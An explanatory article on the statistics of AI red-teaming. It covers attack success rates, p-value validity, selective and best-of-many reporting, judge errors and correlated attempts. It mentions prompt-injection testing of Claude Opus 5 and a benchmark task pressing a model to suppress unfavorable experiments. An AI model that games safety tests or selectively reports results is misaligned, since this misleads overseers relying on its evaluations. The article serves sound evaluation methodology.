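# P-values in AI red-teaming: how repeated tests and selective reporting undermine significance claims

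## What does a p-value promise, and what does a red-team test ask of it?

AI red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI model to find out whether it will do things its developer wants it to refuse. A p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how surprising a set of results would be if a stated assumption were true. After a long run of mostly failed attacks, a developer may want to make a claim about safety, for example that attacks succeed less than 5% of the time. A small p-value can support that claim, but only if the developer ran and reported the test in a particular way, which is hard to do in red-teaming. Developers run many tests and publish only some of them, and they can keep testing until they get the result they want. The attacks in a batch may also be so similar that a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred independent trials would.

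### Attempts, scenarios and judges

Red-teaming began as a search for examples of misbehavior, and much of it still is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe this use in *Comparison requires valid measurement* as a kind of "existence proof", because a tester who gets a model to misbehave once has shown, without statistics, that it can. Increasingly, testers also want rates, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that worked.

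A reported success rate can be the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. An attempt is one attack on the model. A scenario is one test situation or attack goal, and testers may make many attempts on it. The per-scenario figure can therefore be far higher than the per-attempt figure. If each attempt at some goal has a 1% chance of working, 392 attempts will produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99^392, about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a published comparison of two attack methods, in which the method with a success rate of 0.89 got, in effect, 392 tries at each goal and the method with a rate of 0.31 got one.

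A red-team test also needs a judge to decide whether each attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another AI model. Judges miss real successes and flag harmless answers, and these errors need not cancel out. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's outputs. But the mix of misses and false alarms differs between the models, so the measured success rate is on average 46% against one and 60% against the other.

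Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one try and work on the next. The attack success rate in a test is therefore an estimate of the model's failure rate, which is the probability that an attack from a stated population succeeds under stated conditions. A poor choice of population can make a test misleading even when the statistics are sound. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests about politics that one published test set treated as forbidden. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. Even if a success rate over those ten requests is accurate and its p-value is small, it may have little to do with policy violations.

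### The guarantee and where it comes from

To test a claim statistically, a tester provisionally assumes that some hypothesis, called the null hypothesis or just the null, is true and checks how well the data fit it. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of getting results at least as extreme as those observed. Before the test, the tester picks a significance level, by custom often 0.05, and rejects the null if the p-value is at or below that level. Rejecting a true null is a type I error.

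A p-value will probably change if the same test is run again with fresh attempts, so one can ask how it behaves over many repetitions. A p-value is valid if, whenever the null is true, it falls at or below u with probability at most u, for every u between 0 and 1. For example, a tester who rejects the null whenever the p-value is at or below 0.05 will reject a true null at most 5% of the time. This guarantee doesn't tell us how probable the null is, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the null is true.

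The simplest case combines a null that specifies a single exact distribution for the data (a simple null) with a test statistic, the tester's summary of the data, that varies continuously. Let T be the statistic, with large values counting against the null, and let G(t) be the probability under the null that T is at least t. The p-value is then G(T), the probability that the null would produce a value at least as large as the one observed. Because T is continuous, G falls from 1 to 0 without jumps, so for any threshold u between 0 and 1, some value t has G(t) = u. The p-value is at or below u exactly when T is at least t, which happens under the null with probability G(t) = u.

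So in this case the probability of a p-value at or below u is exactly u, for every u. In other words, the p-value is uniformly distributed, by an argument called the probability integral transform. When the null is true, a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03 is just as likely as one between 0.92 and 0.93, so p-values do not cluster near 1, and a tester who computes enough of them will see small ones.

Red-team results do not fit this simple case, for two reasons that *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis* (2017) also gives for p-values in general. Counts of successful attacks are discrete, and the null hypothesis in a safety test is usually composite, meaning that it covers a range of failure rates.

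When the test statistic is discrete, the p-value can take only certain values, and G now comes down in steps. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (Roquain, 2010) gives a small example. The test statistic is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely under the null, and high numbers count as evidence against the null. A draw of 10 gives a p-value of 0.1, a draw of 9 gives 0.2, and so on. Under the null, the chance of a p-value at or below 0.2 is 0.2, but the chance of one at or below 0.25 is also 0.2, because no possible p-value lies between the two. The chance of a p-value at or below u therefore equals u when u is a possible p-value, and is less than u otherwise.

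A composite null contains more than one distribution, so the standard approach is to compute the p-value under each one and report the largest. If the true distribution is a member of the null other than the one that gives the largest p-value, small p-values are even rarer. Roquain proves that, when the null is true, a p-value built this way is at most u with probability at most u, for both discrete data and composite nulls. That probability need not equal u, but the upper bound is enough to limit type I errors.

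### Fifty-nine attempts

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's failure rate is below 5%. The null hypothesis is that the failure rate is 5% or more, and rejecting this "unsafe null" is evidence of safety. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, use the same setup to choose settings for an already trained AI model. For each candidate setting, the null is that its risk is above the limit, and they approve the setting only if they reject that null based on the data.

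The developer makes a batch of 59 independent attempts, where a batch is a set of attempts that together yield one p-value. Few failures count as evidence against the unsafe null. A run with few failures is most likely, among all the rates the null allows, when the rate is exactly 5%, so that is the worst case and the p-value comes from there:

- No failures: 0.95^59 = 0.0485.
- One failure: add the probability of exactly one, 59 × 0.05 × 0.95^58 = 0.151, for a total of about 0.199.
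- Two failures: add the probability of exactly two, 0.230, for a total of about 0.429.

At a significance level of 0.05, the model passes a test of 59 attempts only if it has no failures. A smaller test could not produce a pass even with no failures, since 58 attempts without a failure give a p-value of 0.051.

The table gives the probability that the p-value is at or below various thresholds, for a model exactly at the limit and for one twice as bad. The values show how the p-value can be valid without being uniform.

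| Threshold u | Uniform p-value | True failure rate 5% | True failure rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0485 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0485 | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.199 | 0.015 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.429 | 0.057 |

No entry in the last two columns exceeds the threshold in its row, which is all that validity requires. The third column falls short of a uniform distribution because the data are discrete. The last column falls much further short because a 10% failure rate lies well inside the null. The top row contains zeros because 59 attempts cannot produce a p-value below 0.0485, even if the model never fails. A developer who wants to reject at 0.01 needs at least 90 attempts.

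Statisticians call a p-value conservative when small values are less likely under the null hypothesis than they would be under a uniform distribution. Habiger and Rudra (2026), in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values*, study ways to reduce the conservativeness that comes from discreteness. One existing remedy, the randomized p-value, uses an independent random number to make the distribution exactly uniform again. That may suit an analysis that combines thousands of p-values, but it would make a single release decision depend partly on the random number.

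A conservative test protects the public from a bad model, but it can also fail a good one. A model with a true failure rate of 1%, one-fifth of the limit, gets through 59 attempts without a failure only about 55% of the time. This 55% is the test's power, the probability of rejecting the null when the null is false. Power also depends on the formula used to calculate the p-value. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a p-value for any data between 0 and 1, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value. It is valid for attack counts, but for 59 attempts and no failures it comes to 0.74, while the exact binomial calculation gives 0.0485. It would take 600 attempts without a failure to bring the Hoeffding p-value under 0.05.

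### The unsafe null and the safe null

A tester can also test the opposite null hypothesis, the safe null, which is that the failure rate is 5% or less. Rejecting it is evidence of a problem. The p-value is then the probability of getting at least the observed number of failures if the rate is 5%. With 59 attempts, six failures give a p-value of 0.074 and seven give 0.027, so it takes at least seven failures to reject the safe null at the 0.05 level.

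A batch with one to six failures rejects neither null, so it shows neither that the model is safe nor that it is unsafe. The wording of a report can still mislead readers, because "we found no significant evidence that the failure rate exceeds 5%" is true but sounds like a pass.

Failing to reject the safe null is very weak evidence of safety. A model with a true failure rate of 10%, double the limit, will fail six times or fewer in 59 attempts about 62% of the time, which is too few failures to reject the null. With only ten attempts, rejection takes three failures, so the same model passes about 93% of the time. With no attempts, it always passes. Treating a failure to reject the safe null as evidence of safety therefore makes the test easier to pass the less a developer tests. Using the unsafe null instead gives developers a reason to test more, because they cannot reject it with too few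 attempts.

A batch of n attempts with no failures still gives an upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate. The limit is the largest rate r that would produce a clean run at least 5% of the time. It satisfies (1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/n when r is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, for series of more than 30 cases. They took it from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong.

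For 59 clean attempts, the rule gives 3/59, or 5.1%. The exact bound is 4.95%, just under the limit, as it must be when the p-value is just under 0.05. According to The Decoder's news report *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as it worked in a web browser succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. By the same rule, that is compatible with a per-scenario failure rate of up to about 2.3%, assuming the scenarios behave like independent draws from the situations that matter. This is a good result, but the difference between 2% and zero matters a lot for an assistant that visits millions of web pages.

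### Significance claims without a p-value

Safety reports often print no p-value, but many make statements that only a significance test could back up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 sums up the tests of the model as an agent by saying that it "performed comparably to or better than" its predecessor. In its safety report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI cautions that its measurements of rare bad responses among live users "have wide error bars". OpenAI's 2025 technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that can check content against a policy, calls a small difference from another OpenAI model "not statistically significant".

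Error bars and phrases such as "within noise" are closely related to p-values. A properly built 95% error bar covers the values that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject, so a reader who takes a limit outside the bar as ruled out is in effect rejecting a null hypothesis. "Within noise" means that a p-value was, or would have been, above the cut-off. The null in such a comparison is usually that two models have the same failure rate. Like the null that a model is safe, it will nearly always survive a small enough test. "No significant difference from the previous model" can therefore mean either that the models are alike or that the test was too small to detect a difference. The error bar is worth reporting because its width helps readers tell which.

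### What the tester has to settle in advance

The figure of 0.0485 is correct for a procedure in which the tester chooses the null, the batch size, the judge and the method of analysis before the first attempt, the attempts are independent, and the developer publishes the result whatever it is. If any of these conditions changes, the same calculation can still give 0.0485, but without the guarantee.

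If the batch contains one failure, the p-value depends on the limit set in the null hypothesis. With a limit of 5%, the p-value is 0.199 and the model does not pass. With a limit of 8%, it is 0.045. A developer who chooses 8% after seeing the result can report a significant p-value without any error in the calculation, but if they would have moved the limit to wherever the data allowed, their risk of a type I error was never 5%. Choosing the significance level after seeing the result causes the same problem. Farzaneh and Simeone warn against reading a p-value as the level at which one would have rejected the null, because nobody chose that level beforehand.

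If someone rereads the one attack that the judge marked as successful and decides that the model's answer was harmless, the p-value drops from 0.199 to 0.0485. The second reading may well be right, since judges do raise false alarms. But nobody had a reason to reread the other 58 answers for successes the judge had missed, and correcting only the false alarms biases the p-value downward. Even if the judge is chosen in advance, its mistakes can make the p-value misleading. Suppose it misses one real success in five and never raises a false alarm. A model with a true failure rate of 5% then appears to fail 4% of the time, and the chance that it shows no failures in 59 attempts is 0.96^59, or 9%, nearly twice the reported p-value of 0.0485.

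The model under test also has to stay the same. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and a result applies only to the snapshot tested. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic states that its evaluations come from the final snapshot, with safeguards included, unless it specifies otherwise.

Red-teaming is most likely to violate the remaining conditions. If the 59 attempts are variations on a handful of attacks, multiplying 0.95 by itself 59 times is the wrong calculation. If the tester watches the results and stops when they look good, the batch size was not fixed in advance, as the calculation requires. And if the developer runs several batches and publishes the cleanest, the published p-value is the smallest of several, which falls below 0.05 more often than any single one does.

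## What happens to a p-value when only the best of many tests is reported?

How often the smallest of several p-values falls below 0.05 depends on how many there are. Suppose a developer runs m tests, every null hypothesis is true, and the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The smallest p-value is above a threshold u only if all of them are. Each one is above u with probability 1 − u, so all m are above it with probability (1 − u)^m. The smallest is therefore at or below u with probability

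1 − (1 − u)^m.

For a single test, this equals u, as it should for a valid p-value. For two or more tests, it is larger than u at every threshold u between 0 and 1. The smallest p-value is therefore not a valid p-value, even if each of the m tests was sound.

| Number of tests m | Chance that the smallest p-value is at most 0.05 | Median of the smallest p-value | Chance of at least one clean batch of 59 at a 5% failure rate |
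|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.50 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.13 | 22% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.067 | 39% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.034 | 63% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.007 | 99.3% |

Setting the formula equal to one half gives the median smallest p-value, u = 1 − 0.5^(1/m). For 20 tests it is about 0.034, so a developer who tests 20 true null hypotheses and publishes only the best result will usually publish one that looks significant at the 0.05 level.

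The formula assumes independent tests. If the tests overlap, the chance of a small p-value usually grows more slowly as tests are added, and 20 copies of the same test are no more likely to produce one than a single test. The chance can't exceed m times u, however much the tests overlap. For five tests at the 0.05 level, that limit is 25%, slightly above the 23% in the table.

*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for AI models doing scientific work, includes a task in which the model plays the first author of a paper. The supervisor wants to publish the one significant result from 12 experiments (p = 0.031) and suppress the other 11. If none of the 12 effects were real and the experiments were independent, the smallest p-value would still be 0.031 or lower about 31% of the time.

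### Twenty batches of 59 attempts

A model that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 0.0485 chance of getting through the 59-attempt test without a failure. Over 20 batches, the chance of at least one clean batch is 1 − (1 − 0.0485)^20, or 63%. The developer can then truthfully report from that batch that the model withstood all 59 attacks, with a p-value of 0.0485.

A developer could also keep running batches until one comes out clean. At a 5% failure rate, this takes about 21 batches on average (1/0.0485), or some 1,200 attempts, and half the time 14 batches are enough. The chance of at least one clean batch in 20 is lower for worse models, at 24% with a 7% failure rate and 4% with a 10% failure rate. Retesting the 10% model until a batch is clean takes about 500 batches on average. So among models that ought to fail, selective reporting is most likely to pass those near the limit, where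 the release decision is also hardest.

Pooling all 20 batches gives 1,180 attempts, of which about 59 are expected to succeed if the failure rate is 5%. Even when at least one batch has no successes, the expected total is about 57. With 59 successes, the p-value against the unsafe null is about 0.53, so the pooled results provide no evidence of safety.

A safe model is more likely to pass a pooled test than a single batch. A model with a 1% failure rate will fail about 12 times in 1,180 attempts, and a test of that size allows up to 46 failures. The same model passes a single batch of 59 only about 55% of the time. But pooling makes sense only if every batch tests the same model against the same population of attacks. If the developer retrained the model between batches, the pooled rate is an average over several models and may not describe the one on sale.

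### Publishing only significant results

Another rule is to publish a result only if its p-value is 0.05 or less. A reader who knows this rule can allow for it without knowing how many tests the developer ran. When the null is true and p-values are uniform, 5% of them are at or below 0.05 and 3% are at or below 0.03, so 3/5 of the published p-values are at or below 0.03. The published p-values are uniform between 0 and 0.05, and a published 0.03 is only as surprising as an ordinary p-value of 0.6. A published p-value has to be 0.0025 or less to be as surprising as an ordinary 0.05.

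Under this rule, a published p-value from the 59-attempt test carries no information about how often the model fails. Only 0.0485 is low enough to publish, so every published result has that value, whether the model fails 0.1% of the time or 10%.

*P-Curve* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014) introduced a test for selective reporting based on the p-curve, the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies. The curve is flat if none of the effects exist, and small values predominate if some do. In studies with 79% power, for example, p-values below 0.01 are about 18 times as common as p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. Researchers who try one analysis after another and stop as soon as they reach significance produce a curve with too many values just under 0.05.

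To test for a surplus of small values, the method divides each p-value by 0.05 and combines the results. In one of the paper's examples, three studies have p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04, which become 0.02, 0.04 and 0.8. The sum of their natural logarithms, multiplied by −2, is 14.7. If all three null hypotheses were true, this total would follow a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, two for each p-value, and would be at least that large 2.2% of the time. Selective reporting alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the three results.

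The authors also tried the method on real psychology papers. They suspected that some researchers adjust for a control variable only when the simpler analysis finds no significant effect, so they collected 20 experiments that reported results only with such an adjustment. The p-values in these experiments bunched towards 0.05. In a comparison set of 20 studies without signs of such searching, small p-values were more common.

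P-curve needs several p-values, and each must test the hypothesis of interest, be independent of the others and be uniform under the null. Red-team results are counts, so their p-values aren't uniform. For example, a model passes a test of 200 attempts against a 5% limit if four attacks or fewer succeed, and four successes give a p-value of 0.026. No possible result gives a p-value between 0.026 and 0.05. For a model at the limit, the probability that a published p-value is 0.026 or lower is therefore 1, but p-curve divides the p-value by 0.05 and gets 0.53. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not formally cover discrete tests, although it gave tolerable results when they simulated comparisons of proportions.

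Best-of-many reporting is a more serious problem for p-curve, because it can imitate a real effect. If only the smallest p-value is reported from each set of 20 tests of true nulls, 62% of the reported values at or below 0.05 are also at or below 0.025, compared with 50% for a flat curve. With sets of 100, the share is 93%. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, credit the psychologists Ulrich and Miller with the objection that the original tests miss this practice. P-curve's inventors later added a version that uses only p-values below 0.025. This reduces the distortion, but with sets of 20, 56% of the values in that range are still in its lower half.

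Morey and Davis-Stober recommend against using p-curve tests. One of the faults they identify is that stronger evidence in one study can make the combined evidence look weaker. Simonsohn (2025) replied in *P-curve works in practice* that such faults exist but seldom matter. When he lowered every p-value in simulated sets of about ten studies by 0.001, the combined evidence got weaker in less than 3% of cases. P-curve may be good enough for a large scientific literature, but it is not much help to the reader of a safety report with one or two p-values, who needs to know how many tests the developer ran.

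### Hidden tests

Even a developer who wants to disclose that number may not know it. Every decision about a test that could reasonably have gone another way is a potential extra test. In red-teaming the decisions include:

- which snapshot of the model to test, or which snapshot's results to publish
- which set of attack prompts to use, and when to stop revising it
- which judge to trust, and what instructions to give it
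- whether to report all harm categories together or only some of them
- what limit to set on the failure rate, or what score from the judge counts as a success
- which attempts to exclude, for example because of a technical error or an unclear answer

Three snapshots, four prompt sets, two judges, five ways of grouping harm categories, two thresholds and two exclusion rules give 480 versions of the test. Many of these reuse the same outputs, so they are far from independent. But a developer who can choose among them after seeing the results is much more likely to get a significant result than one who runs a single test.

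Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that this freedom is especially dangerous in AI research because another run takes seconds and costs pennies. In human studies, the cost of recruiting participants at least slows the search down. She tested for anchoring in language models, which is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which differed in model, wording, treatment of outliers and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and presented the agreement as evidence of robustness.

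Published scores suggest that developers end up with favorable choices. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that computers can search and compare it. For most of these models, the reported benchmark score was above the model's median score across a range of plausible prompts. This can happen without any intent to mislead if a developer reports the prompt that worked best during development. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, list failing to report unsuccessful prompts among the practices that make such research hard to replicate.

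The best-known estimate of how much a few such choices can raise the false-positive rate comes from Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011). *False-Positive Psychology* simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed, usually with 20 observations in each of two groups, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at 0.05. The table pairs each choice in the paper with a comparable one in red-teaming.

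| Choice open to the researcher | Comparable choice in red-teaming | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | Use either of two judges, or their average score | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first result is not significant | Extend a batch that has not passed | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender in some way, or not at all | Adjust for the type of prompt, or not | 11.7% |
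| Report any two of three groups, or all three | Leave out a harm category, or keep them all | 12.6% |
| All four | All four | 60.7% |

The exact percentages apply to the simulated experiments and would be different for attack counts, but the choices add up quickly in both cases. In the simulations, none of the four choices alone raises the error rate much above 12%, while a researcher who can make all four is more likely than not to find an effect that doesn't exist.

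Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show how convincing a selectively reported result can look. In their first write-up, they reported, accurately, that 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and that those who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. The full account included 34 students, a third song and about a dozen questions. The researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, and without adjusting for the age of the students' fathers, the p-value was 0.33.

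Researchers can check whether a result came from searching by fixing all their choices and testing again on something new. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applies this approach to studies that use language models to label data. A researcher may adjust the prompts until existing models appear to support the desired effect, but must then repeat the analysis on the first eligible model released after the plan is registered. The paper evaluates this method on tasks in which the effect is absent by construction. In red-teaming, the new material would be a fresh batch of attacks on the same model. A developer with one clean batch out of 20 could fix every choice, commit to publishing the next result and run one more batch. A model at the 5% limit would pass that batch only 4.85% of the time.

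### One analysis, many possible ones

A developer who has run only one analysis can have the same problem. Suppose a red team makes 59 attempts in each of six harm categories against a model that fails 5% of the time in all of them. The team sees that no attack succeeded in the cybersecurity category, makes that result the headline because cybersecurity is a serious concern, and calculates a single p-value of 0.0485. If fraud had been the category with no successful attacks, the team would have had good reasons to lead with fraud instead. The real risk of a false claim of safety is therefore 26%, the chance that at least one of the six categories has no successful attacks.

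In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) contrast a researcher who tries many tests and publishes the best with one who performs a single reasonable test but would have performed a different one on different data. They think the second case is far more common, and that researchers overlook it because they know they haven't been fishing for results. One of their examples is a study of arm size and political attitudes in men. The researchers' decision to drop two survey questions that seemed unreliable for American participants may have been sensible, but it depended on the data, and it made a nonsignificant effect significant.

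Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value depends on data nobody saw, because it takes in results more extreme than the observed ones. Calculating it correctly requires knowing what the researcher would have done with those other results, so even analyses that were never run can matter. A red team that ran only one test therefore also has to be able to say that it would have run the same test whatever the attempts had shown. The easiest way to make that believable is to write a plan beforehand.

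How much selective reporting matters depends on how safe the model is. Gelman and Loken point out that multiple comparisons would not be a big problem if effects and samples were large and measurements were accurate. If attacks succeed once in 10,000 attempts, nearly any reasonable choice of category or judge will give a reassuring result. These choices matter most when batches are small and the failure rate is close to the limit.

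### Reporting the worst of many batches

Some testers, such as an outside critic or a red team that has to justify its budget, want a bad result. The same arithmetic then produces false alarms. If a model's true failure rate is exactly at the 5% limit, it has a 2.7% chance of failing at least seven of 59 attempts, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis that the model is safe. In 20 batches of 59 attempts, the chance of at least one such rejection is 43%. The tester can then publish an attack success rate of 7 in 59, or 12%, for a model whose true rate is 5%.

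Selection can also happen among repeated tries of the same request. One published study tried 160 requests once each on a version of Meta's Llama 2 and recorded a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues tried the same requests 50 times each, under somewhat different settings, and counted a request as successful if any of the 50 tries worked. Their rate was 83%, which is the share of requests that worked at least once rather than the share of tries that worked.

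This kind of selection does not undermine the claim that a failure exists at all. The null hypothesis for that claim is that the model never produces the forbidden output, so the chance of a success is zero no matter how many attempts are made. A single real success therefore disproves the null, and no p-value is needed. The tester can search as widely as possible and report only the hits, but those hits alone reveal almost nothing about the failure rate, because one success could have come from ten attempts or from a million.

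The success does have to be real, and judges make mistakes. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a judge reports will on average be

(true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)).

The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. If the model never fails, the reported rate equals the false-positive rate. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1% will flag about 10 of 1,000 harmless outputs and is almost certain to flag at least one, so an unchecked hit does not show that the model failed.

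Even when some attacks succeed, most of the outputs a judge flags as harmful can be harmless. Suppose five of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge catches 80% of real successes but also flags 1% of harmless outputs. It will flag about four real successes and ten harmless outputs, so fewer than a third of the flagged outputs are real successes, and the reported success rate is 1.4% instead of 0.5%. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that counted answers containing no words as successful attacks, and another study in which two judges often misclassified a characteristic safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful.

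The remedy is to recheck the 14 flagged outputs, which takes far less time than reading all 1,000. A second automated judge can help. If it also had a 1% false-positive rate and its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would wrongly confirm an average of only 0.1 of the ten false hits. But outputs that confuse one judge are likely to confuse another, so a person who knows the policy should make the final decision on any hit that matters.

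If an attack works again when testers rerun it, the first success is much less likely to have come from a logging error or the wrong version of the model. A model failure that testers can reproduce and confirm by reading the output is about as strong as red-team evidence gets. If the attack doesn't work again, that proves little, because an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more tries. The saved output still proves that the original failure happened, provided a careful reader has confirmed it and the logs identify the model version.

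Rechecking only the hits is enough to prove that a failure exists. Reporting a failure rate also requires rereading a random sample of the outputs the judge passed as harmless.

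## Are repeated attacks on one model independent trials?

A developer can plan a single test in advance, publish the result whatever it is, and still report a p-value that is too small. The p-value of 0.0485 for a clean batch of 59 attempts is correct only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the results of some attempts give no information about the results of the others.

Repeated attacks on one model are usually not independent, because the result of one attempt gives some information about the results of others. Attempts on the same scenario share whatever makes that scenario easy or hard for the model. Testers often write many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse its near-copies. Skilled attackers also use what they learn from each attempt to choose the next.

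### Sixty attempts on six scenarios

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of six scenarios and none of the 60 succeeds. If the attempts were independent, the p-value against a 5% success rate would be 0.95^60, or 0.046. But suppose every attack works in 5% of all possible scenarios and no attack works in the rest. Attacks still succeed 5% of the time on average, but nine of the ten attempts on each scenario are redundant. All 60 attempts will fail whenever all six scenarios come from the other 95%, which happens with probability 0.95^6, or 74%.

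Most models will fall somewhere between these extremes. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike attempts on the same scenario are. It is 0 if every scenario has the same success probability and 1 if each scenario either always or never yields to attack. With n attempts per scenario, the variance of the measured success rate is larger than it would be for independent attempts by a factor called the design effect:

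1 + (n − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect for ten attempts per scenario is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 60 attempts are about as informative as 11 independent ones. The last column of the table assumes that success probabilities across scenarios follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1.

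| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Chance of a clean batch at a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 32 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 41% |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 74% |

The effective sample size is only a rough guide to the p-value. Eleven independent attempts would all fail 57% of the time, compared with 41% in the table. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) therefore recommends modeling the clusters directly when calculating an error bar. Kaur also points out that even weak correlation matters when clusters are large. If a test set consists of families of 25 similar prompts and ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 294 independent ones.

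More attempts on the same scenarios can't make up for having too few scenarios. Repeated attempts on one scenario give no more information than 1/ρ independent attempts, where ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, each scenario counts as at most two independent attempts, so six scenarios count as at most 12.

The p-value of 0.046 is valid, and even conservative, if the developer's claim covers only these six scenarios. An attack that works 30% of the time on one scenario and never on the other five also has an average success rate of 5%, but ten attempts on each scenario would all fail only 2.8% of the time, rather than 4.6%. The p-value becomes unreliable when the developer generalizes to scenarios outside the test, as safety claims nearly always do.

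In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744. Error bars that treated all the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99. Correlations in red-teaming may be quite different, since they depend on the model, the scenarios and how randomly the model chooses its words. A tester can estimate them from a pilot with two or three attempts per scenario, but the estimate will be poor if almost no attempts succeed.

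### Attackers who learn

Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if each prompt is shaped by the replies to earlier ones. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate their evidence by counting the prompts within such a campaign as separate trials.

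Counting campaigns makes the sample much smaller, but each campaign can provide more evidence. If a red team's campaigns break unsafe models at least 90% of the time, two independent failed campaigns give a p-value of 0.1^2, or 0.01, against the null hypothesis that the model is unsafe in that sense. The developer has to establish the 90% figure separately, by running the same campaign on a model known to have the weakness. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them. To show that campaigns succeed less than 5% of the time, the developer would still need 59 failed campaigns. Some methods allow the attacker to adapt within a campaign, but they test a different null hypothesis.

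### Standard errors clustered by scenario

The usual way to allow for clusters in language-model evaluations comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller borrowed the method from the social sciences. He treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population and calculates the standard error from the clusters. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and a 95% error bar usually extends about two standard errors in each direction.

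In red-teaming, the method compares the number of successes in each scenario with the number expected at the overall success rate. It squares these differences, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the total number of attempts. Suppose six of the 60 attempts succeed, all on the same scenario. The overall rate is 10%, so one success is expected per scenario. The difference is 5 for one scenario and −1 for each of the other five, and the squares add up to 30. The clustered standard error is √30/60, or 9.1 percentage points, compared with 3.9 if the attempts were independent.

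Miller found gaps of this size in real tests of Anthropic models. On a reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On a set of mathematics problems translated into many languages, the ratio was 1.88. If a tester asks each question several times, Miller advises averaging the scores for each question and calculating the standard error from those averages.

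Clustered standard errors are unreliable in small tests and useless when every attack fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that both the ordinary and clustered standard errors are zero when every result is the same. If 60 out of 60 attacks fail, the error bar on the success rate runs from 0% to 0%. In their simulations of small clustered tests, Miller's error bars contained the true value less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success probability did well at every sample size, but it had an advantage because the 
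data were simulated from that same model.

*evalci* (2026) introduces a software library that calculates clustered standard errors, in response to their slow adoption. It states that most evaluation results still appear without any error bar.

### Success within k attempts

A tester can avoid the problem of correlated attempts by recording one result per scenario: whether any of k attempts succeeded. If no attempt succeeds in any of 59 independently chosen scenarios, the p-value is again 0.0485, however correlated the attempts within a scenario are. The null hypothesis is now that attackers can succeed within k attempts in at least 5% of scenarios. This rate is different from the success rate of single attempts, and neither can be calculated from the other alone.

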